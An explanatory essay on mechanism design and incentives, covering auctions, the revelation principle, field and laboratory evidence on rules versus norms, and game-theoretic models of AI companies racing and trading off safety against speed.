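# Mechanism design and incentives for cooperation on AI safety

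## How mechanism design works

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies which rules would lead self-interested people or organisations to a good outcome when each knows things the others do not. Economists use it to study auctions, voting systems, regulation and the funding of public goods such as clean air. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for founding and developing it. Artificial intelligence is among its newest applications. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) treat a regulator as writing the rules and AI companies as responding to them.

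Mechanism design came out of an argument about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planning could match the performance of free markets, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. According to Maskin's *Mechanism Design* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz was frustrated that the dispute left key terms undefined and that both sides lacked the mathematics to settle it. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every combination of them. Markets and planning boards are both mechanisms in this sense, so economists could compare them. In 1972 he added the question of why anyone would send a true message. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) dates the theory's wide usefulness from that step.

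### Games and equilibria

A game is a situation in which each actor's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is an actor's plan for what to do, given what it knows. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. A strategy is dominant if it is an actor's best choice whatever the others do, so an actor that has one doesn't need to predict their choices.

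The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that appears in the lecture slides *Algorithmic game theory* (2019), two suspects face prison on weak evidence, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Reading the payoffs as years in prison gives this table:

| | Second suspect stays silent | Second suspect betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **First suspect stays silent** | 1 year each | First 3 years, second goes free |
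| **First suspect betrays** | First goes free, second 3 years | 2 years each |

Each suspect serves one year less by betraying, whatever the other does. Betrayal is therefore the dominant strategy, and mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, although both suspects would prefer mutual silence.

The problem comes from an externality, a harm or benefit to others from one actor's choice. Betrayal saves the betrayer one year and adds two years to the other suspect's sentence. Suppose a new rule added two years to every betrayer's own sentence, to match that harm. Betrayal would then leave a suspect one year worse off whatever the other suspect did, so silence would be the dominant strategy.

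A narrower penalty, which adds the two extra years only when a suspect betrays a silent partner, produces a different game. Silence is now the best reply to silence (one year against two), but betrayal is still the best reply to betrayal (two years against three). The game therefore has two equilibria. Both suspects stay silent, or both betray, which is worse for both. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each actor prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to. A believable sign that the other suspect will stay silent is enough to secure cooperation, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would only make betrayal safer.

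### Choosing the rules

Most game theory takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. In mechanism design, the theorist starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested play would produce it, which is why Maskin calls it the engineering side of economic theory. Whoever chooses the rules is the designer. This is often the seller in an auction, the framers of the constitution in national elections, and the home buyer and the builder themselves in a building contract.

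A designer usually can't just order the best outcome, because that outcome depends on private information, meaning what an actor knows and the designer does not. The designer can still state the goal exactly, by specifying the outcome it wants for each possible state of the actors' private information. Economists call this rule a social choice function.

Maskin illustrates the problem with an energy authority that must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. Both know whether they currently put more weight on the present or on the future, and the authority does not. Their rankings are as follows:

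| Rank | Alice, present | Bob, present | Alice, future | Bob, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, so its social choice function prescribes oil in the present-minded state and gas in the future-minded one. Asking the consumers which state holds does not work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and will always answer "future", while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and will always answer "present". Their answers conflict, so the authority tosses a coin and chooses the right fuel half the time.

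Maskin's solution has Alice pick a row of a small grid and Bob pick a column at the same time, instead of asking them questions. The cell where the row and column meet determines the fuel.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | oil | coal |
| **Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In the present-minded state, Left is dominant for Bob, who prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice, expecting Left, picks Top because she prefers oil to nuclear, so the result is oil. In the future-minded state, Bottom is dominant for Alice, and Bob, expecting Bottom, picks Right, so the result is gas. The authority gets the fuel it wanted in both states without learning which state it was in, and neither consumer has to care about the authority's goal.

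Designers also face hidden action, which is conduct they cannot observe directly. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, works through a project that needs 100 in capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time and gains a private benefit worth 30. Investors see only whether the project succeeds, so pay can depend only on that. Diligence raises the manager's expected pay by a quarter of the success payment, and this increase must be at least 30 to make up for the lost benefit. A manager with no money of their own therefore needs a success payment of at least 120, which costs the investors 60 on average. Since the project returns 120 on average and needs 100 in capital, the investors would lose 40 on average, so they decline it even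 though it would be worthwhile under diligent management. If the manager puts up personal assets and loses them on failure, the necessary payment falls, and the investors break even once the manager has 40 at stake.

The requirement that actors do at least as well through diligence as through abuse is an incentive constraint. A mechanism is incentive compatible if it meets all such constraints, so that each actor's best choice is to report honestly or follow the rule. In some mechanisms honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever other actors do, while in others it is best only for an actor who expects everyone else to be honest too.

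A mechanism usually must also satisfy a participation constraint, which requires that each actor do at least as well by joining as by staying out. Without this constraint, the investors in Myerson's example could make a penniless manager work diligently for no pay by threatening a severe enough punishment for failure. Nobody would freely accept such a job, and Myerson compares the arrangement to the forced labour of Soviet industrialisation.

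### The second-price auction

The standard example of an incentive-compatible mechanism is the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey proposed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose a seller offers a painting to three bidders. It is worth 100 to Dana, 80 to Erik and 50 to Farah, and each knows only their own value. If all three bid honestly, Dana wins, pays 80 and gains 20.

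Dana cannot improve on this. Any bid above 80 wins at the same price, because Erik's bid sets the price, and any bid below 80 loses the painting and the gain of 20. Erik gains nothing by bidding honestly, but to win he would have to outbid Dana and pay 100 for a painting worth 80 to him. Farah would lose 50 by doing the same.

An honest bid wins the painting at a profit if it is worth more to the bidder than the highest rival bid, and avoids a loss if it is worth less. A false bid can only leave that result unchanged or make it worse, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy, even if the rivals bid foolishly or dishonestly.

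Other payment rules lack this property. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* points out that if the painting went free to whoever claimed the highest value, everyone would exaggerate without limit. If winners paid their own bids, Dana would gain nothing by bidding her full value of 100, so she would bid less, and how much less would depend on what she expected Erik to bid. Vickrey solved the simplest case, in which every bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. With three bidders, each offers two-thirds of what the object is worth to them. When bidders are less alike, the object can go to someone who values it less than another bidder does. Vickrey thought it a great advantage of the second-price rule that bidders no longer needed to study one another.

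Vickrey also saw that the auction could fail if bidders colluded or the seller cheated. A seller who saw Dana's bid could add a false bid of 99 and take nearly all of her gain, so Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids before the seller saw any of them.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found the general principle of which Vickrey's auction is one case. Each actor reports how much every possible outcome is worth to it in money. The designer picks the outcome with the highest total and charges each actor the cost that its presence imposes on the others. In Nisan's notation, actor *i* pays

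$$p_i = \max_b \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(b) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a)$$

where *a* is the chosen outcome, *b* ranges over all possible outcomes, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the reported value of an outcome to actor *j*. The left-hand term is the best total the others could have had without actor *i*. The right-hand term is the total they actually get. Without Dana, the painting would have gone to Erik and produced 80 of value; with Dana there, the others get nothing, so she pays 80. Removing Erik or Farah would change nothing for anyone else, so they pay nothing.

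Honesty is dominant here because an actor's net gain is the total that the designer is trying to maximise, minus a sum that the actor's own report cannot affect. That total is the actor's own value for the chosen outcome plus everyone else's. A false report can only steer the designer towards an outcome with a lower total, and the liar bears the loss. The two-year penalty for betrayal worked the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, by making each suspect bear the harm done to the other.

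The payments may not equal the project's cost, however. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and three residents value it at 50, 40 and 30. The total of 120 exceeds the cost, so the town should build it. Each resident pays the cost minus the other two residents' values, which comes to 30, 20 and 10, so the town collects only 60. Nisan shows that a shortfall is the usual result for public projects. Other versions of the scheme collect too much, and returning the surplus to the participants would remove their reason to be honest.

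Practical uses are rare, and Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain why with the example of a sale of two radio-spectrum licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and has no use for a single licence. Two smaller bidders each value one licence at $0.5 billion. The pair ought to go to the large bidder. But if both small bidders claim a value of $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because given the other's claim, neither appears to make anyone else worse off by taking part. This cannot happen when every bidder regards the licences as substitutes for each other. When some bidder wants only the whole package, two bidders can sometimes gain by lying together, even under a rule that prevents any bidder from gaining by lying alone.

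### The revelation principle

A designer could in theory choose from countless auctions, ballots, negotiations and contracts. The revelation principle, which Gibbard first formulated in 1973 and Myerson and other economists later extended, makes the search manageable. If any mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, an incentive-compatible mechanism in which actors simply report their private information can produce it too.

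1. Take any mechanism and any equilibrium of it. Each actor has a strategy that turns its private information into a message, which may be a lie.
2. Build a new mechanism in which actors report their private information to the designer. The designer works out the message that each actor's old strategy would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages.
3. If everyone reports truthfully, the messages are the same as before, and so is the outcome.
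4. If an actor could gain by a false report, it would gain because the designer sent a different message on its behalf. The actor could have sent that message itself under the old mechanism. Since the old strategies were an equilibrium, no such gain existed.

In effect, the designer builds the participants' lies into the rules, so they have no reason to lie themselves. Myerson gives an example in which a seller values an object at either 0 or 80 and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100, with every combination equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and proposes a price halfway between. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of 0 expects a profit of 30 from telling the truth and 45 from claiming 80, so honesty by both is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest, so they trade only when the buyer's value is 100, at a price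 of 90. The mediator could get the same result with honest reports by ignoring the seller's report and offering the object at 90.

The principle also lets theorists prove that no mechanism can achieve a given outcome, since they need to check only the honest ones. Myerson uses it to show that every mechanism in this example has at least a one in twelve chance of missing a worthwhile trade. The best mechanism sometimes has to call off a deal with a trader who claims the less favourable value, because otherwise every trader would claim it.

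The principle does not guarantee that the good equilibrium will be the only one. A double auction, where buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, has infinitely many equilibria, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that they range from the best attainable result to no gain at all. Maskin asked in 1977 which social choice functions a designer could achieve in every equilibrium. He found a necessary condition, now called monotonicity: if an outcome is right in one state, it must also be right in any other state where no actor has come to rank it lower against any alternative. With at least three actors, monotonicity is also sufficient if no single actor can veto an outcome that all the others rank first. Three actors are easier to govern than two because the designer can identify a lone deviator among three, but may be unable to tell which of two actors departed from the plan.

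The principle also does not guarantee a balanced budget, as the bridge example showed. Its proof assumes that the actors tell the designer everything they know, and that the designer keeps it confidential and applies the announced rule. Bidders who expected the auctioneer to exploit their bids would have no reason to bid honestly. Hurwicz later took up the question of who guards the guardians.

### Two impossibility results

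Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under any voting rule that doesn't let one member dictate the result, a voter can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. This holds when a group chooses among three or more alternatives, any of which could win, and members may rank them in any order. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that voluntary bargaining can't be relied on to find all the available gains. When a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object, and either might value it more, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade while leaving both free to walk away and needing no outside subsidy.

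There are ways around each theorem, but each has a drawback. Payments are one way around the Gibbard-Satterthwaite result, because they let a designer measure how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule completes every worthwhile trade between buyer and seller, but it requires a subsidy because the buyer pays the seller's value, the seller receives the buyer's higher value, and the designer makes up the difference. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to fund public goods efficiently and balance the budget by requiring only that honesty be best on average. Some people would rather stay out of their scheme once they know their own position, so it works only where participation is compulsory.

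Voluntary participation makes joint projects harder to carry out when many actors are involved. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if a public project needs unanimous consent, the probability of funding it falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project could make them all better off. As a historical parallel, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that French villages, which required unanimity to drain marshes or enclose open fields, did so much later than English villages, which had no such requirement. The Academy cautiously suggests that this difference helps explain why English farm productivity grew faster than French between 1600 and 1800.

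## The claim that systems shape behaviour

A designer who changes the rules expects people to act differently. Many writers on politics, business and AI make the broader claim that people's conduct depends more on the systems they work in than on their character. This claim has three versions of differing strength, and evidence for one may not support another.

The weak version of the claim is that a new rule will cause at least some people to act differently some of the time. Few social scientists would dispute this. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), called institutions the rules of the game in a society and argued that they structure people's incentives in politics and trade.

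The claim is that changing the rules usually changes behaviour more than changing the people does. The management writer Peter Senge argued in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) that different people placed in the same system tend to produce similar results. Karpf (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He accepts that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is sincerely worried about AI's dangers. But he thinks commercial ambition easily warps good intentions, and that outside monitoring of AI companies will fail unless a government enforces it.

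The strong claim is that a system's structure determines how people behave, no matter who holds the positions in it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career arguing against one form of this claim. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), she wrote that many policy analysts had concluded from Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on "the tragedy of the commons" that people who share a fishery or a forest can't stop themselves from ruining it, and that an outside authority must stop them. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the idea to competition in general. Competitors who won't sacrifice some other value for an advantage lose to those who will, so replacing one competitor with a kinder one changes little in the end. Some readers also find the strong claim in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which argues that very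 different states behave alike because there is no authority above them. Waltz later wrote that structures push states in certain directions without determining what they do.

The prisoner's dilemma does not prove the strong claim, because betrayal is the dominant strategy only if the suspects care little enough about each other, and the table of prison sentences leaves out how much they care. Betrayal adds twice as many years to the other suspect's sentence as it takes off the betrayer's. A suspect who minds a year of the other's sentence more than half a year of their own will therefore stay silent, whatever the other does. How much it matters who holds the posts depends on how much people differ in such concerns, and on how large the rewards and penalties are by comparison.

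### From the claim to a policy

People who accept the middle claim often conclude that reformers should change the incentives, not the people. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People's conduct in a role depends on the rewards and penalties attached to it.
2. Different people in that role would respond to those rewards and penalties in much the same way, so replacing or persuading them would change little.
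3. Reformers can predict how people will respond to new rewards and penalties.
4. Someone is able and willing to introduce them.

The weak claim supplies only premise 1. Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, and people who make the argument often leave premises 3 and 4 unstated. Even if all four premises hold, the words "not the people" are justified only if a rule works equally well whatever people think of it. If it works only among those who accept it, reformers have to attend to both the rules and the people.

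### Parking in New York

Diplomats at the United Nations are a good test of premise 2, because people from nearly every country hold similar jobs in the same part of Manhattan. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines, and in five years they accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) compared the tickets of 149 countries' missions with an index of each country's corruption, based mostly on surveys of experts and investors.

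Diplomats who had nothing to fear from parking illegally did so at very different rates, so structure alone does not fix behaviour. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, Egypt's 141 and Nigeria's 59, while those of Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. In the statistical model, moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's is associated with a drop of about 80% in the rate of violations. Differences in national income do not explain this, and a similar pattern appears in tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN. The fit is loose, though, with a raw correlation of only 0.18 between corruption score and tickets per diplomat. Kuwait, the worst offender, scored as less corrupt than average, while Colombia and Ecuador scored as more corrupt than average but had no unpaid tickets.

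In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to strip the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid parking tickets. The city promptly removed plates from cars belonging to 30 countries, and unpaid tickets fell by more than 98%. Egypt's rate fell from 141 unpaid tickets per diplomat a year to one every three years.

Fisman and Miguel's model uses logarithms, so the coefficients have to be exponentiated to give ratios of tickets. The coefficient on corruption is 0.48, and Nigeria and Norway are 3.36 points apart on the index, so a gap in home-country norms as large as theirs is associated with a roughly fivefold difference in tickets (*e*<sup>0.48 × 3.36</sup> ≈ 5). The coefficient on enforcement is 4.41, so enforcement is associated with a difference of about eightyfold (*e*<sup>4.41</sup> ≈ 82).

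This supports the middle claim in the case of parking. The fall was also immediate, so it can't have come from a change in who held the posts. But the comparison is uneven, because the city went from no penalty to one that took away the privilege, while nobody made a similar effort to change the diplomats' norms. Norms also still mattered under the new rule. Diplomats from more corrupt countries continued to collect more tickets than others, in roughly the same proportion as before, though the numbers were now tiny.

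Rules and norms also affected each other. Diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large among those from the least corrupt countries. People who had parked legally out of habit or principle seem to have slowly learned that nobody would make them pay the fines.

### A fine that increased lateness

Losing diplomatic plates is a serious penalty, but a small penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay late if parents arrived after closing time at 4 p.m. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six randomly chosen centres announced a fine for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child (just under $3), which a babysitter earned in 30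 to 40 minutes. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres, roughly doubled on average, and did not come back down when the fine ended.

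Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they could imagine that an owner might eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child. When the owner imposed only a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst they had to fear. They tested how late they could be, and removing the fine gave them no new reason to worry.

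The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw lateness. Before the fine, they saw the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse that patience. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. Economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces a motive that was already restraining people. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) calls this explanation intuitively powerful.

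Both explanations fit the same inequality. Let *v* be what arriving late is worth to a parent, *f* the fine, and *m* everything else that holds the parent back, whether guilt or fear of something worse. Before the fine, the parent comes late when *v* > *m*. If the fine lowers *m* to *m′*, the parent comes late when *v* > *f* + *m′*. Lateness rises when

$$m - m' > f$$

which means that the parent has lost more restraint than the fine adds. When the fine ends, only *m′* is left, so lateness stays high.

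The inequality also implies that a large enough fine should still work, as Gneezy and Rustichini accept, because a fine can remove at most all of *m*, and *f* can be larger than that. Small incentives can backfire. In a related experiment, they paid people a flat 60 shekels to answer questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

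Results from ten day-care centres in one city are limited evidence for a general law, but they are enough to show that premise 3 can fail. The new rule did change behaviour, but in a direction nobody intended.

### Agreements and sanctions in the laboratory

The day-care centres imposed their fine without asking the parents. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups whose members could make agreements, punish one another, or both.

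Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could put each token into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a shared pool, whose return per token fell as the group put more in. If the group puts *X* tokens into the pool, its gain over the safe return is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), which is highest at 36 tokens. The gain of a player who puts in *x* of those tokens is proportional to *x*(72 − *X*). If the other seven players each put in 8 tokens, this player also does best by putting in 8. In equilibrium, the group therefore puts in 64 tokens and makes 39% of the maximum gain. If it puts in more than 72, it earns less than it would have from the safe investment alone.

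To punish someone, a player paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents, and the other player lost between 10 and 80 cents. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives these results for the games with 25 tokens, where overuse was most tempting:

| What players could do | Share of the best possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor punish | 21% | 21% |
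| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punish, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then punish | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt punishment | 93% | 90% |

Ostrom's 1998 paper has different figures for some of these games, including a small loss where players could neither talk nor punish, but the overall pattern is the same.

Regular discussion more than tripled the groups' gains. Standard game theory predicts no effect, because nobody enforced the promises players made and so talking changed no one's payoffs. To explain the result, Ostrom emphasizes the chance to reach an agreement, build trust and scold the group when someone broke a promise. Information doesn't seem to be the reason, because when another researcher simply told players which joint strategy would pay best, the effect lasted one round.

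Punishment without discussion left groups worse off than no punishment. Players used it too freely, and a few seem to have taken revenge on people they only suspected of having fined them. The power to punish was far more useful to players who had talked first, and most useful in groups that had voted for it.

The result for voting needs some caution, because the groups chose for themselves whether to adopt penalties. Four of the six with that option did. The other two made 56% of the best possible gain and broke their agreements 42% of the time, against 4% in the groups with penalties. The four may have been more cooperative to begin with. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) dealt with this in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* by assigning which of 40 groups could vote on the rules and which could enforce them. Cooperation was strongest in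 the groups that could do both.

It is less certain whether punishment adds much to an agreement. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which punishment did not raise cooperation, with or without discussion, while informal agreements did.

These experiments are stronger evidence against "change the incentives" than against "change the rules". Ostrom classes permission to talk as a rule, but it worked without changing anyone's rewards or penalties. The experiments also count against the strong claim, since most groups avoided the tragedy that their payoffs seemed to make inevitable. Ostrom reports that many communities with real forests and fisheries have avoided it too.

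### Who takes part and who writes the rules

Rules also help decide who holds the posts, so changing rules and changing people are not fully separate. A company that promotes whoever ships products fastest will probably end up with managers who care a lot about speed. Communities that share a fishery or forest often select members deliberately. According to Ostrom, their rules tend to admit people who live permanently nearby and have a long-term stake in the resource, because they are more likely to be trustworthy. A company's practices can also affect who joins it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for.

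Selection is one more way for rules to shape behaviour, as defenders of the middle claim can reply, but it would have no effect if everyone acted alike once in the post. It also works on a different timescale. The diplomats responded to the parking penalty at once, whereas an organisation may need years to replace its managers, and they may stay long after it has dropped the rule that brought them in. Selection may also explain part of the difference in diplomats' parking that Fisman and Miguel attribute to national norms, since governments choose whom they send.

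A further objection, to premise 4, is that rules exist only if people choose to make them. The parking penalty existed only because city and federal officials wanted it. In Ostrom's laboratory, all six groups had the same opportunity to adopt penalties, but two did not. Writing rules takes effort and benefits everyone in the group, so standard theory predicts that self-interested players will leave the work to others.

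Somebody eventually has to act without a rule that rewards them for doing so. The usual reply is that reformers should look at the rule-writers' own incentives, but someone has to set those too. Ostrom criticises policy analysts for avoiding this problem by assuming that the people who use a resource are selfish and short-sighted, while the officials who regulate it serve the public interest.

### Structure and responsibility

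People can also use the influence of systems as an excuse, as when an executive makes the strong claim in their own defence by saying that competition left no choice. The parking records are a reason to doubt such excuses, because many diplomats obeyed the law even though none had to pay fines. An incentive can make bad conduct more likely without making it unavoidable, and how far it excuses someone depends on what they would have lost by acting differently. A company that might lose its market by holding back a product for safety reasons has a better excuse than a diplomat who would lose a few minutes by parking legally, though even the company's excuse is not always sufficient.

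Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster are not fixed, and that they depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Karpf trusts rules more than choices, but he still criticises Amodei for not being worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. These positions are consistent, because a reformer explains conduct by its incentives to find out what to change, while blame depends on what the person could reasonably have done instead.

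Blame can also be an incentive. In Ostrom's experiments, a scolding from the group was often enough to make a promise-breaker cooperate again, even though nobody knew who had broken the promise. If the players had excused every defection as a product of the game, they would have given up the easiest penalty to impose.

### What mechanism design needs

Mechanism design depends on the weak claim and one further assumption, that people respond to incentives predictably enough for a designer to work out what they will do under an untried rule. It does not depend on the middle claim, because a good rule is worth having even if better people would help more.

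Mechanism design fits badly with the strong claim that actors' positions fix their behaviour. A seller holds a second-price auction because the bidders value the painting differently and the seller doesn't know by how much. If the bidders' position fixed their behaviour, the seller would have nothing to find out. The theory also doesn't require people to be selfish. An actor's preferences can reflect loyalty, guilt or a concern for safety, like Bob's in Maskin's example of the energy authority.

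Behaviour under a given set of rules is still hard to predict. In Ostrom's games without discussion, players with 10 tokens came close to the equilibrium result on average, but individuals rarely invested the 8 tokens the theory predicted. They used rules of thumb, such as investing more whenever the pool had just paid better than the safe option, so investment repeatedly rose and fell. In the early rounds, groups whose players had 25 tokens each did far worse than the theory predicted.

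Designers also usually assume that a new rule does not change people's preferences. The day-care result fits this assumption if parents only learned from the small fine that the owners were lenient, which a more careful designer would have foreseen. If the fine changed how parents felt about lateness, the problem is harder, because the designer would need to predict how a rule will change the motives it is supposed to work on. Ostrom advises treating every new rule as an experiment that may fail.

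## Why competing AI developers may cut safety

Several kinds of game can produce a race between AI developers, and they need different remedies, so a designer who wants developers to take more care has to know which game they are playing. The prisoner's dilemma is one such game. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition by July 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" stopped any one lab from slowing down alone, which Axios called a classic prisoner's dilemma.

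### Two labs and three games

Suppose two labs are developing an advanced AI model, and each can be careful or fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both labs make the same choice, each is equally likely to win, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80% of the time. A disaster would leave both labs with nothing, but there is no risk of one if both are careful.

If only one lab is fast, the risk of disaster is 20%. The fast lab's expected payoff is 0.8 × 80 = 64, and its careful rival's is 0.8 × 20 = 16. If both labs are fast, the risk rises to 40% and each lab's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The table also includes two cases in which speed is more dangerous.

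| Disaster risk with one fast lab, with two | Both careful | One fast | Both fast | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40% | 50 each | fast 64, careful 16 | 30 each | prisoner's dilemma |
| 50%, 70% | 50 each | fast 40, careful 10 | 15 each | assurance game |
| 50%, 90% | 50 each | fast 40, careful 10 | 5 each | careful is dominant |

At risks of 20% and 40%, going fast raises a lab's payoff by 14, whatever its rival does, and lowers the rival's payoff by 34. Someone therefore has to change the payoffs, for example by imposing a penalty of more than 14 for going fast.

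At 50% and 70%, a lab does best by matching its rival. It prefers to be careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will be. The labs don't need a penalty if each can get good enough evidence of what the other is doing. At 50% and 90%, each lab would be careful even if it knew its rival was going fast, so a designer only has to make sure both labs understand the danger.

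If one fast lab creates a 20% risk and two create an 80% risk, a lab does best by being fast when its rival is careful (a payoff of 64 rather than 50) and careful when its rival is fast (16 rather than 10). Game theorists call this a game of chicken, in which each lab wants to convince the other that it will not back down.

Labs act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real risk. In a model from RAND, the American policy research organisation, the decision to accelerate similarly depends on the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived dangers. Labs may also disagree about the risks. Suppose one lab believes they are 20% and 40%, while the other believes they are 50% and 70%. The optimist goes fast whatever its rival does. The pessimist would prefer both labs to be careful, but if it expects its rival to go fast, it does so too, because its expected payoff is 15 from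 going fast and 10 from being careful. One optimistic lab can therefore start a race that the other considers a terrible mistake.

### Dangers that a lab cannot avoid alone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit every competitor equally doesn't affect their decisions, so they race however bad it would be. In the two-lab example, this happens if a second fast lab adds no danger. If the risk is 90% with either one fast lab or two, a lab facing a fast rival expects a payoff of 5 from speed and 2 from care, so it goes fast. The same comparison favours speed at any risk below 100%.

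But this argument applies only to a lab that expects its rival to race. Against a careful rival, a lab expects a payoff of 50 from being careful and 8 from racing. If both labs are careful, neither gains by switching to racing, so mutual care is also an equilibrium.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which two sides each choose whether to build superintelligent AI or pause. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If winning is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, building against a rival who pauses is worthwhile only when the probability of disaster is below

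$$\frac{W}{W + D}$$

Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (unless losing the race does the loser so little harm that both sides prefer racing to a mutual pause). Above it, the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, have put the probability of disaster at 10% or more.

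The two-lab example is less favourable to caution because it treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If each lab counted a disaster as a loss of 100, care would be dominant even at risks of 20% and 40%. Against a careful rival, a lab would expect 44 from speed and 50 from care. Against a fast rival, it would expect −10 from speed and −4 from care. Whether competing developers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on whether their leaders think human extinction is worse than commercial defeat.

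### Rivals, enmity and information

A developer chooses how much risk to run, and the number and attitudes of its rivals affect that choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

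A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill affects the result more than cutting corners does.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, all teams choose the same safety level and have the same 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

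$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

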